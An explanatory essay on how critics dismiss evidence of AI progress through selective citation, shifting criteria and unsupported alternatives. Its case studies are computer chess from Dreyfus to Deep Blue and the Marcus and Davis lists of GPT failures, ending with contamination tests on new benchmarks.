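# Rhetorical tactics used to dismiss evidence of AI progress

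## Three patterns of dismissal and how they differ from fair doubt

People have argued about progress in artificial intelligence (AI) for as long as the field has existed, and the arguments tend to run the same way. A company or research group announces that a system has done something new, and critics reply that the claim is false or overstated. Some critics test the claim by rerunning the experiment, looking for errors or trying the system on fresh problems. Others leave it untested and turn attention elsewhere, mostly in three ways: selective citation, shifting criteria and unsupported alternatives.

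An invented exchange shows all three. A developer reports that its new large language model (a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems) solves 70 of 100 geometry problems, where last year's model solved 40. A critic who said last year that a score of 60 would be real progress now posts ten problems the new model got wrong and writes: "Look at these. Anyway, solving set problems was never the point, because real mathematicians come up with their own. It obviously memorized the answers, and nothing will change until somebody invents a completely new kind of AI."

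Every sentence of that reply could be true, but the reply gives no reason to doubt the claim that the score rose from 40 to 70.

### The patterns defined

Selective citation means reporting evidence that favors one conclusion and leaving out comparable evidence that does not. The critic above listed ten of the thirty failures and none of the seventy successes. Selective citation need not be deliberate. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) traces one case in research on language processing. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting text to the passages in SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing systems). The additions did not fool people, but the best system in the study fell from 81 points out of 100 to 39. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on the same altered passages, but papers from 2020 still cited the 2017 result as a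 fact about current systems.

Bowman attributes this to sloppy communication, and part of the cause is delay. Careful studies of a model's weaknesses come out long after the model does. In a random sample of ten such papers from a 2021 conference, Bowman found none that examined a model newer than summer 2019. Anyone reviewing that literature would compare the successes of the newest systems with the failures of old ones. In this report, "tactic" therefore describes an argument as written, without implying anything about the writer's intent.

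Shifting criteria means replacing the standard for success after a system has met it, without explaining why the old standard was wrong. Someone who rejected a test before any machine passed it has not shifted criteria. Neither has someone who explains what the test failed to measure, since that is an argument others can check. The same person must also have held both standards. Neither skeptic has shifted criteria if one said in 2015 that machines would never write a decent essay and another says in 2025 that essays prove little.

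An essay on the science website Edge compares this double standard to a movable fence in a baseball park. The team owner Bill Veeck described putting one in right field that went up when the visitors batted and came down for the home team. Skeptics of AI progress do something similar when they accept one screenshot as proof that a model fails but demand a controlled trial before believing that it succeeds. Enthusiasts about AI progress do the reverse when they accept a company's demonstration video but dismiss every failure as bad prompting.

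An unsupported alternative is a rival account that someone puts forward without evidence. It comes in two kinds, which need different evidence.

One kind offers another explanation of the result, such as "it memorized the answers". This is a serious hypothesis. Training data can include test questions or their answers, which researchers call contamination. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) points out how hard this is to rule out for models trained on much of the internet. A test that controls what the system was trained on can provide evidence about the suspicion. In SCAN, a set of artificial commands that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, a network learns to turn phrases such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and is then tested on combinations left out of its training. The doubters were right about the early networks, which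 did far worse on the new combinations than on the old ones. Many later networks reached good or even perfect accuracy.

A looser version of the same move is to say that a language model is "only" doing statistics or "only" predicting the next word. Millière and Buckner call this the Redescription Fallacy. A piano is a collection of hammers hitting strings, but it doesn't follow that it cannot produce harmony. The argument is valid only with evidence that a system that predicts the next word cannot do the thing in question.

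The other kind of claim is that only a new paradigm can do it. Such a claim can have support. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave detailed reasons for thinking that neural networks could not explain how thoughts are built from parts, unless the networks merely implemented a system of symbols and rules. Their argument had implications for tests like SCAN, and results on those tests count somewhat against its stronger readings. In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a standard network on a stream of artificial tasks, and it matched human accuracy and patterns of error with no explicit rules built in. Millière and Buckner treat such results as tentative evidence that built-in rules may be unnecessary. The critic in the invented exchange, by contrast, gives readers nothing to check, neither a problem that current methods will fail to solve nor a result from the new kind of AI.

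### Where the list comes from

People who study the rejection of science catalogued most of this before anyone applied it to AI. Hoofnagle and Hoofnagle (2007), in *What is Denialism?*, proposed that people who reject well-established findings, whatever the subject, argue in the same five ways. Diethelm and McKee (2009), in *Denialism*, worked these up into five marks for readers in public health:

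- Conspiracy. If nearly all scientists agree, that shows they are colluding.
- Fake experts. The tobacco industry, for example, recruited scientists to counter the evidence on second-hand smoke.
- Selectivity. Campaigners against vaccines kept citing a paper on 12 children that hinted at a link with autism, although 10 of its 13 authors had retracted the suggestion.
- Impossible expectations. Some who deny climate change object that nobody has accurate temperature records from before the thermometer. Philip Morris promoted a rule under which an exposure that no more than doubled the odds of a disease would not count as a cause.
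- Misrepresentation and logical fallacies, such as straw men and false analogies.

Selectivity applies to AI unchanged, as selective citation, and so do the ordinary fallacies, which appear in every kind of argument. The Hoofnagles used "moving goalposts" as another name for impossible expectations, but Cook (2020), in *A history of FLICC*, distinguishes impossible expectations (asking for unrealistic certainty) from moving goalposts (asking for more evidence after getting the evidence one asked for). Both also apply to AI, but moving goalposts are more common there because machines keep meeting the standards that people set. The unsupported alternative is not one of the five. The closest match is an example that Diethelm and McKee mention in passing, the tobacco industry's efforts to blame smokers' diseases on other causes, from stress to keeping pet birds.

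The remaining two marks, conspiracy and fake experts, fit badly. Someone who says a company exaggerates what its product can do is alleging an ordinary commercial interest, which doesn't require a conspiracy. Diethelm and McKee describe fake experts as people whose views contradict established knowledge, so the label applies only where such knowledge exists.

Diethelm and McKee's cases all involve an overwhelming scientific consensus, and denial means making it look as if there is a debate when there is none. The main difference with AI is that there is a real debate about what it can do. A finding about one AI model may not hold for its successor a year later, whereas the effect of tobacco on lungs doesn't change over fifty years of study. AI also draws a wider range of critics. In *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, Collins contrasts AI with the detection of gravitational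 waves, where critics stick to narrow technical objections, and suggests that the range is wider because a machine that thinks like a human seems to bear on everything about humans.

Particular results can be beyond dispute, such as who won a chess match, but there is no settled view on how capable AI is overall or where it is heading. Whether "denial" is a fair word for AI critics at all is also disputed. Diethelm and McKee advise scientists to expose the tactics instead of debating the subject, which makes sense for smoking because the answer is known. With AI, spotting a cherry-picked list shows only that the list is weak evidence, and the critic who made it may still be right about the model.

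### The AI effect

One cause of shifting criteria is the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck gave the classic description, which Daring Fireball (2016) reproduces. She wrote that a chorus of critics answered "That's not thinking" whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers.

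The computer scientist Larry Tesler put it more concisely around 1970. He is usually quoted as saying "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but he corrected this in his *CV*: "What I actually said was: 'Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet'". The misquotation is a joke about a research field that never gets credit, but Tesler explained that his point was about how many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence. For them, whatever a machine or an animal can do has to be something other than intelligence.

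An experiment by Benoît Monin and Erik Santoro gives some support for this. About 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they then rated how essential each of 20 traits is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that people think machines lack, such as personality and morality. So reading about AI can change people's idea of what makes them human, but the experiment did not test whether they would also deny a machine credit for a task it had just mastered.

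The AI effect is easy to overuse as an explanation. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to judge a machine by whether it could pass for a person in written conversation. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that language models now pass, and attributes the complaint that passing teaches nothing about AI partly to the AI effect. That may be true of some critics, but people had criticized the test for decades before any machine passed it, so those early critics cannot have been reacting to a machine's success. People can also be right to reclassify a task. Playing checkers well may take less thought than everyone assumed, and a machine may have been the first to show it.

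### What ten failures are worth

The old geometry model passes 40 of 100 tasks and the new one passes 70, so someone could publish a list of ten failures by either. If the list doesn't name the model, readers can't tell from the number of failures which one it describes.

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence favors neither side. If someone compiled the list by looking for failures, they were certain to find ten with either model, since the old one had 60 and the new one 30. The ratio is therefore 1, and the list is useless for judging progress. The same is true of a list of ten successes, since the old model has 40 to choose from and the new one 70.

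Now suppose that the author drew ten tasks at random and the model failed them all. The chance of that is about 1 in 230 for the old model and about 1 in 576,000 for the new one. The ratio is roughly 2,500 to 1 in favor of the old model, even though the printed list could be the same ten problems. A mixed result would also be evidence. If a model passes seven of ten random tasks, that favors the new one by nearly eight to one.

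How the examples were chosen therefore matters. Bowman makes this point about whole benchmarks. Some researchers build test sets only from questions that a particular model gets wrong, which helps find weak spots. But anyone can build such a set against any model that makes errors, and the model will score zero on it by construction. Because people disagree about many questions of language, one could even build a set on which a careful human scores zero. Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current one, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a model like it.

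A single example can refute an absolute claim. One arithmetic mistake refutes a developer's claim that a model never makes any, and one correct proof refutes a critic's claim that no model can prove a certain theorem. Hand-picked lists mislead when people use them to answer a question about rates or trends.

### When a new standard is fair

Standards sometimes should change, and the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offers a way to tell a good change from an evasion. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, a 1973 BBC radio talk, he observed that scientists do not drop a theory merely because a fact contradicts it. They adjust its supporting assumptions, and they are often right to do so. He called a research programme progressive if the adjusted theory makes new predictions that come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only accommodate what is already known.

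The standard illustration is the discovery of Neptune. Uranus did not move as Newton's theory said it should. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. Unlike a mere excuse, this could be tested, because they also calculated where the planet had to be, and Johann Galle found it there with a telescope. Ptolemy's followers, who put the Earth at the center of the universe, dealt with planetary motions that didn't fit their model by adding epicycles, small circles whose centers moved along the planets' larger ones. In the usual telling, which simplifies the history, each new circle fitted the known motions but led to no new predictions.

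Lakatos was writing about theories, but his idea can also be applied to standards of success. A revised standard is sound if it explains why the old one was misleading and makes a new prediction that someone can check. The critic of the geometry model could have written: "All 100 problems come from published textbooks, so a high score may reflect recall. On 100 newly written problems of the same difficulty, I expect the new model to fall back to about 40." This would also change the standard, but fairly. If the model then scored 68, the critic would be wrong, but everyone would have learned something. "Solving set problems was never the point" neither explains why the old standard was misleading nor makes a prediction.

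The 2026 essay *Summits and Goalposts* applies Lakatos to AI in this way and counts the successive ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks as good revisions, because each one specifies in advance what the next ability would look like. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a progressive programme must make novel predictions, and some of them must come true. A critic who names a new barrier every year, with good reasons each time, and sees AI overcome every one has met only the first condition. Although each revision was fair on its own, the underlying belief that machines of this type lack the ability in question is now doubtful.

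Lakatos also thought researchers could honestly stick with a losing programme and try to turn it around, as long as its record stayed public, and he warned that a young programme may need decades to get going. Someone who believes in a different route to AI can therefore keep working on it in good faith, but a system that hasn't been built is not evidence against a result that someone else already has.

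### Four questions that run together

Many of these disputes go on because the two sides are answering different questions, such as whether the system can do the task, how reliably it does it, how it does it, and whether it is useful.

Reliability, usefulness and similarity to human thinking can occur in almost any combination. A pocket calculator is very useful for long division and almost perfectly reliable, but it works nothing like a schoolchild's mind. A model that finds a correct proof once in fifty attempts is unreliable, but mathematicians may still find it very useful if a computer can check all fifty quickly. Reliability also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and number of attempts that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Two people may therefore both be honest when one reports that a model can't do a task and the other reports that it did the task yesterday.

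How a model produces its answers is the hardest question to settle from outside. Millière and Buckner note that even when a network combines familiar parts correctly, as on the SCAN benchmark, behavior alone cannot show whether it has learned something like symbols and rules or works in some other way. To find out, researchers have to look at the processing inside the model.

Bowman describes a case in which a claim about how a system works was presented as a claim about what it can do. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman finds the argument convincing if meaning is the relation between language and the world outside it, but it can't be used to predict how well such a system will translate a letter. Later papers cited it as though it could. Bowman worries that people who run a system, and can see that it works for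 their purposes, will have little reason to trust researchers who tell them that it understands nothing. They may then ignore the same researchers' accurate warnings that it is biased.

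## Computer chess, 1965 to 1997

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. He also predicted that within the same ten years computers would prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics would admire. It took forty years for a computer to beat the world chess champion in a match.

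Muehlhauser (2016), reviewing early predictions about AI, quotes a history of the field according to which its young founders believed that anyone who got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellect. On that view, a machine that played chess like a champion would be most of the way to thinking.

Progress was poor. A chess program that Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. In 1965, people had good reason to doubt that a computer would become chess champion by 1967.

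### What Dreyfus wrote

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made that defeat famous in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. After reviewing the existing chess programs, he concluded, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", and added in the same sentence that "the world championship tournament is only two years away". In context, he was describing the state of chess programs in 1965 and taking a jab at Simon's deadline.

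But the paper also contains a forecast. A program choosing a move has to consider the opponent's replies, its own answers to those replies and so on, and the number of positions multiplies at every step. Programmers tried to control this growth with heuristics, or rules of thumb for picking promising moves. Dreyfus objected that every known heuristic either excluded some good moves or failed to stop the growth. He thought human players avoid the problem because a vague awareness of the whole board draws them to one interesting area before they work through particular moves.

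Dreyfus doubted that a programmer could write that awareness down as rules, and he used danger as his example. Whether an attacked piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether a forced checkmate is possible. A more refined definition needs more of these factors, but some of them depend in turn on which pieces are in danger, so the definition becomes circular. He wrote that the limits of such a program would at that point be "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice".

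He therefore classed chess among the activities that digital computers could handle only to a small extent. He argued that significant progress in these activities would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and he concluded about AI in general that "the boundary is near".

Dreyfus noted in a footnote that programs without heuristics had done as well as programs with them, or better, wherever anyone had compared the two, including in chess. He correctly took this as a failure of the attempt to imitate human thought, but it was also a hint about how a machine might win without imitating people.

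### The game against Mac Hack

In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game to Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had arranged the game. It showed little about the program's strength. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017), written by a chess coach, calls Dreyfus "simply a beginner".

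In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), Greenblatt recalled that Mac Hack drew one game and lost four in its first tournament, won one and lost four in its second, and won three and drew one in its third. It earned a rating of 1400, which the museum describes as the level of a good high-school player. By 1967 a program could play amateur chess but had no chance of meeting Simon's deadline. Yet in 1968 Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, wrote that machines could play at championship level.

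A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with a single line from Dreyfus's paper as its only comment. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) reproduces the line as "no chess program can play even amateur chess", with an ellipsis in place of the word "Still". Without that word, the line is easier to read as a claim that no program ever could. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction.

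Later retellings made Hubert Dreyfus's claim about computer chess stronger. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Mac Hack* page, Greenblatt remembered him saying something like "computers will never be any good for chess". In the Chess.com article *MacHack Attack*, the story of one lost game becomes a claim that no program could beat a ten-year-old.

Dreyfus was right about the sentence, but his defense of it left out the rest of the paper. A claim that computers have limits in principle, and that those limits are near, is a prediction even without a date. By 1972 he was writing that Mac Hack seemed to have stopped improving, and that this was to be expected given the limitations of digital computers.

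Papert argued that Dreyfus faced a dilemma. If Dreyfus says that Mac Hack is not a significant development because it isn't world champion and doesn't think like a person, then his boundary for what computers can do lies beyond what most people can do, and researchers who hope to match ordinary human competence are not deluding themselves. If he admits that it is significant, then his method has already put the boundary in the wrong place once, and nobody can tell where else to trust it.

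Papert also showed that Dreyfus quoted selectively. To show how far the hype had gone, Dreyfus cited the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1959 claim that machines could answer a master's moves correctly into the middle game. He left out the next sentence, where Wiener added that when the machines go wrong "they will go very wrong and commit absurdities". Most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from an anthology of early work. They ran on tiny computers and were probably full of bugs, so they are weak evidence about the limits of all digital computers.

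Papert's memo is furious, but its anger should not decide whether Dreyfus was right. Muehlhauser, who read Dreyfus's 1965 paper half a century later expecting to dislike it, judged its criticism of 1960s AI largely correct and found that opponents often misrepresented it. He adds that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the day. That reading is fair to much of the paper, but the forecast about chess was wrong even on that reading, because the machine that eventually won was a digital computer running a much-improved version of a method that already existed in 1965.

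### How Deep Blue played

People outside Simon's circle also expected too much of chess. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but that they would be generally intelligent rather than just chess programs. Such a program, he thought, might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

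IBM's Deep Blue, a chess machine, combined search with an evaluation function. The search tries out moves, the replies to them, the answers to those replies and so on. It can rarely reach the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and applies the evaluation function, a formula that scores the position on features such as the pieces left on the board and the safety of the king. The program then works backward from these scores, assuming that each side will choose its best move. Deep Blue's formula had about 8,000 features, and grandmasters helped the engineers adjust them.

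A chess program can misjudge a position if its search stops partway through an exchange of pieces. Greenblatt gave the example of a program that stops searching at "queen takes queen" and scores the position as a queen ahead, when a pawn is about to take back. Mac Hack therefore followed exchanges to the end before scoring the position, and Deep Blue did something similar on a much larger scale.

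Dreyfus had worried about the multiplying number of positions, which a well-known shortcut slows but does not stop. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a player has about 36 possible moves, and the shortcut cuts the effective number to about six. As soon as one reply shows that a move is worse than another already examined, the program stops looking at further replies to that move. Unlike the heuristics that Dreyfus criticized, this never discards a move that would have changed the decision.

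Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second. Looking twelve turns ahead (six for each player) would have taken it about 750 years with 36 options at every turn, and about 11 seconds with six.

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version the year before. A grandmaster writing in *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (1997) had expected him to win easily again and was "stunned by the outcome", though he also thought Kasparov had prepared badly.

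Deep Blue's win refuted the claim that no computer could beat the world champion in a match. It was much weaker evidence that Deep Blue was the better player, because only three games were decisive, and two equal players would each have an even chance of winning most of them.

### Kasparov's suspicion

After losing the second game to Deep Blue, Kasparov hinted that a person had intervened. Deep Blue could have won pawns with its queen, but it exchanged pawns instead and then moved a bishop to a square where it shut down Kasparov's counterplay. Computers of the time usually took material when they could, and Kasparov had counted on this one to do so. He compared the game to the "hand of God" goal, which Diego Maradona had scored with his hand.

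Kasparov's accusation of interference was better than a bare assertion because he could point to particular moves and ask for the machine's records of how it had chosen them. The accusation had to be about interference during a game, because the rules allowed IBM's team to adjust the program between games, and they did.

IBM refused to give Kasparov the logs during the match but later published them. In the logs, the program initially rated the queen move highest. As it searched deeper, that move's score fell, so the program took extra time and switched to the pawn exchange. A search program can therefore arrive at a patient-looking move without human help.

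Since the logs came from IBM, which was itself under suspicion, they couldn't rule out tampering on their own. Stronger evidence came later, when ordinary chess programs began to choose the same moves. In *Deep Thinking* (2017), Kasparov wrote that after years of not knowing, he had concluded that Deep Blue did not cheat, though he remained critical of IBM's behavior.

IBM also turned down a rematch and retired Deep Blue. This is poor evidence of cheating, though many people found it suspicious, because a company that had won honestly would have had just as little to gain from playing again. Without a rematch, it remained unclear whether Deep Blue could have beaten Kasparov over a longer match, or after he had had time to study its games.

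Nobody answered that question about Deep Blue itself, but it was answered for computers in general in 2006, when world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz, a commercial program running on an ordinary PC.

### "It is only brute force"

A far more common reply was to accept the result but deny that it meant much. In 1996, the computer scientist Drew McDermott told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. Days after the match, McDermott (1997) admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that he had been wrong, and noted that many people were now "rushing to assure us" that the machine was not intelligent. They usually argued that it had won by brute force, trying millions of moves without understanding any of them.

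This description of Deep Blue is mostly true, though speed was not everything, since Deep Fritz beat Kramnik while examining about 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, however, overstated the similarity between Deep Blue's search and Kasparov's thinking. His *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007) responds to commentators who insisted that the two were entirely different. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Daniel Dennett on chess, Kasparov, and Deep Blue* (2007), he wrote that, as far as anyone knows, Kasparov's brain is also a "massively parallel search engine" with excellent ways of ignoring unlikely moves.

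People may also choose chess moves by searching, but they search far less than Deep Blue did. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before making a move. Deep Blue could examine 36 billion in three minutes.

The reply is flawed because it changes the criterion from result to method. Simon had predicted a computer chess champion without saying how it would choose its moves. Dennett had heard people go further and say that machines don't really play chess at all. Bioethics Today's *Gary Kasparov and other protein machines* quotes his answer: "Well, then, what would be really playing chess?"

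Not everyone who belittled Deep Blue's win had changed their criteria after seeing the result. Rightly or wrongly, Hartston (1997), in *It doesn't matter if Kasparov loses swing in its step*, had already told newspaper readers on the eve of the last game to ignore Deep Blue whatever happened.

Hofstadter is a harder case because he had put the old standard in print, that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. After Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in 1996, he told the *New York Times*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He now believed that one could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. He had changed his standard, but he did so openly. A program that could do nothing except play chess was about to beat everyone, so he sensibly concluded that chess had never required general intelligence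 and said that he had been wrong.

This part of the revision came from a discovery that also counted against the enthusiasts. AI's founders had expected chess to lead them to the principles behind all intelligent behavior, but according to *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* in Communications of the ACM, researchers eventually mastered chess "only with techniques that had little relevance to other tasks".

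By Lakatos's standard, the brute-force reply does well at explaining why the old test was misleading. The standard also requires a new prediction, and many people who used the reply made none. Others pointed to the board game Go, which has far more possible moves and for which nobody knew how to write a good evaluation function. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. This was a proper test of the reply, and the result was mixed. Deep Blue's methods were never enough to master Go, as the reply implied, but a program that combined search with neural networks beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

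Language use was another proposed test of artificial intelligence. In *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI* (1997), a discussion on a mailing list for humanities scholars, the language technologist Mary Dee Harris argued that nobody knows how people use language, so teaching a computer to use it would count as artificial intelligence. Anyone who adopted that standard in 1997 would have to give today's language models considerable credit.

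In 1965 Dreyfus argued that chess depended on a human grasp of what is relevant. He later called Deep Blue's play impressive but saw no reason to expect computers to do any better where relevance and meaning in concrete situations matter.

A critic could also be unimpressed by Deep Blue without changing their criteria for AI progress. It disappointed John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name and is credited with one of the best-known complaints about the AI effect. Researchers called chess the fruit fly of AI, meaning a simple case for studying general principles, as geneticists study heredity in flies. In a 1997 article in *Science*, McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies for racing, which would have produced some science, but mainly "very fast fruit flies".

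He did not deny that the machine had won, but he objected that it needed many millions of times as much computation as a person to play at that level. He thought this showed how little anyone understood about intelligence. His criticism identified something that could improve. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, beat a leading conventional program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second, though it still examined tens of thousands.

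## Lists of questions that GPT models failed, 2020 to 2026

A conversation with a language model doesn't end in a result that both sides have to accept, as a chess match does, so people who disagreed about these models argued over lists of questions. The best-known lists concern GPT, OpenAI's series of large language models. Their main compilers were Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University.

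In January 2020 Marcus published a set of easy questions that GPT-2 had got wrong. One asked where a person's clothes were if the person had left them at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up. OpenAI had used a great deal of data and computation to train GPT-2, and Marcus took its mistakes as a sign that researchers should consider investing in different approaches. A few months later OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger.

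### How Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3

Marcus and Davis asked OpenAI for access to the new model. As Marcus recounts in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), the company's chief technology officer promised them priority but never followed up. Someone on Twitter lent them access instead, which they used to run about 150 prompts.

Most of the prompts were openings of short stories for GPT-3 to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 wrote that the person was now dead. In another, a lawyer due in court finds a stain on their suit trousers but has a clean, stylish bathing suit. GPT-3 had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court. When asked how to get a dining table through a doorway too narrow for it, GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half.

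Marcus and Davis published their findings in *MIT Technology Review* in August 2020. They sorted the problems into six categories: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. They concluded that GPT-3 wrote fluently but was "not a reliable interpreter of the world".

The article concentrated on failures, but the two also put every prompt and answer online, including the successes. They counted 71 of GPT-3's 157 answers as right, 70 as wrong and 16 as flawed. They warned readers not to make much of these totals, because they had written the prompts to be hard. They had also tried the prompts first on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those it handled sensibly, without recording how many. The tests could therefore show what kinds of mistakes GPT-3 made, but not how often it made them. Publishing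 the full set was still the right way to guard against selective citation, since anyone could check the article against it.

### Alexander's count and Davis's objection

In June 2022 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander predicted that the next versions of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 would fix its many flaws, because later GPT models had soon fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. He gave a newer version of GPT-3 six of the prompts that the original had failed. By his count, which Marcus quotes, it got four of them clearly right.

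Davis then ran the whole 2020 set on the newer version and found a much smaller improvement. The newer version gave fewer absurd answers and got some old questions right, but it also got some questions wrong that the original had answered correctly. Davis pointed out that Alexander could not have noticed these new errors because he had retested only the questions that the original had failed.

This objection is stronger than it may look. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each of 100 questions right. It will fail about 50. If someone retests the same model on those 50, it will pass about 25, so half of its flaws will seem to be gone even though the model hasn't changed. With six such questions, it would get four or more right about a third of the time by luck.

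Something like this may have happened in the original tests. Marcus and Davis had dropped every prompt that AI Dungeon handled well, but GPT-3 still answered 71 of the remaining prompts correctly. AI Dungeon used a different version of the model, so luck may not explain all of these successes, but one failure doesn't show that a model will always fail a prompt.

Alexander's four out of six was thus weak evidence of progress, but his prediction still did well. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could answer most of the questions on a later list of fifteen that Marcus had compiled from GPT-3's failures.

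### One question or a class of questions

Marcus agreed that the models' chance of answering any given question correctly had probably gone up. But he thought their errors still had the same cause, the lack of a "cognitive model" of the world, an internal picture of how things and people behave. Without one, a model might answer the dry-cleaner question correctly and still fail the next question about where things are. About two and a half years later, he restated the point in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, a reply to a critical essay by the journalist Casey Newton. He complained that Newton did not see the difference between improving on a specific example and failing on a general class of errors.

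Knowing the answer to a question is different from having the skill it tests. A child who has memorized that seven times eight is 56 may not know how to multiply. Marcus can also say with some justification that he did not shift his criteria, since the kinds of reasoning he tested in 2020 were already in a book he and Davis published in 2019.

Marcus never said how well a model would have to do for a class of errors to count as fixed. If one new example is enough to show that the class persists, no system or person will ever be free of it. Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, against 63% for GPT-3. One child is a tiny sample, but anyone who infers from GPT-3's mistakes that it had no model of the world at all has to explain why the child's mistakes don't show the same about her.

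Marcus also proposed a bet that had no pass mark. He offered to wager that he and Davis could find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of using GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected them to find many too. Since both sides expected the same outcome, it would have been little evidence for either view. A useful bet would have been about a rate, such as how a model compares with ten-year-olds on new questions of this kind that neither side had picked.

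Marcus also concluded from the failures that models of this type would need something added to them. He favored hybrids that combine a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. He could point to Jurassic-X, a hybrid built by the company AI21, which avoided some mistakes about dates and recent events that a language model alone made. This is evidence that a hybrid can help, but not that a larger or better-trained language model couldn't learn to avoid the same mistakes.

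Alexander countered that GPT-2 and GPT-3 were too small for their poor reasoning to show that a brain-sized network would fail. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training, and GPT-3 had about a hundred billion. He put the human brain at 100 trillion, a figure he himself called irresponsible. By that estimate, GPT-3 was a thousand times smaller than a brain, and GPT-2, which reasoned worse, was a hundred times smaller still. He put the chance that scaling up could produce this kind of reasoning at close to even.

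### Being able to do it and doing it reliably

In normal use, GPT models pick each word partly at random, so two people who ask exactly the same question can get different answers, one right and one wrong. A screenshot of one answer can make it look as if the model always gives that answer.

If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, a skeptic who tries it once has a 30% chance of seeing it fail. An enthusiast who tries it five times has a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one right answer, assuming the attempts are independent. A model that fails once may still be able to answer the question, and one success shows that it can. But at 70% reliability, it will get all five attempts right only 17% of the time, and a job that needs ten such answers in a row will succeed less than 3% of the time if nobody catches the mistakes.

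A success counts for little if a guess could have produced it. Someone who answers a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin will be right at least once in five tries 97% of the time. The attempts may also not be independent. A model that always gets the same 30 questions out of 100 wrong will score 70% too, but giving it five tries at each will not help. Five tries are useful in practice only to someone who can tell which answer is right.

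The wording of a prompt also affects how well a model does, which is part of what researchers mean by elicitation. In 2022 researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question made GPT-3 do much better on some well-known sets of problems. Marcus was suspicious and asked Davis to try it. Davis added it to a question about when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. GPT-3 reasoned that someone would have to bury the cow and that a new cow takes nine months to be born, so the dead one would be alive again in nine months. This was nonsense, but Davis was looking for a failure, and finding one is compatible with the phrase helping on average. OpenAI later trained models to work through problems this way without the phrase, and released the first of these "reasoning models", o1, in 2024.

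### Did the models memorize the answers?

Marcus also suggested that later models might have passed because someone had added his examples to the training data. OpenAI kept that data secret, so outsiders could not check. In his reply to Newton, Marcus went further and wrote that the published examples were "presumably in the training set".

The contamination hypothesis, that later models had memorized the answers, is quite plausible here. The questions had been online since 2020, along with much discussion of the right answers, and OpenAI trained its models on text from the internet. A later model's correct answer to the grape juice story is therefore poor evidence that the model improved. Researchers can check for memorization by giving the model new questions of the same difficulty.

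Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI tested this in 2024 with arithmetic. GSM8K, a popular benchmark of word problems for schoolchildren, had by then been public for more than two years. The researchers had people write about 1,200 new problems without help from language models. They checked that these were as hard as the old ones by comparing measures such as how many steps the problems took and how often people solved them. They kept the new set, GSM1k, private so that it could not leak into training data.

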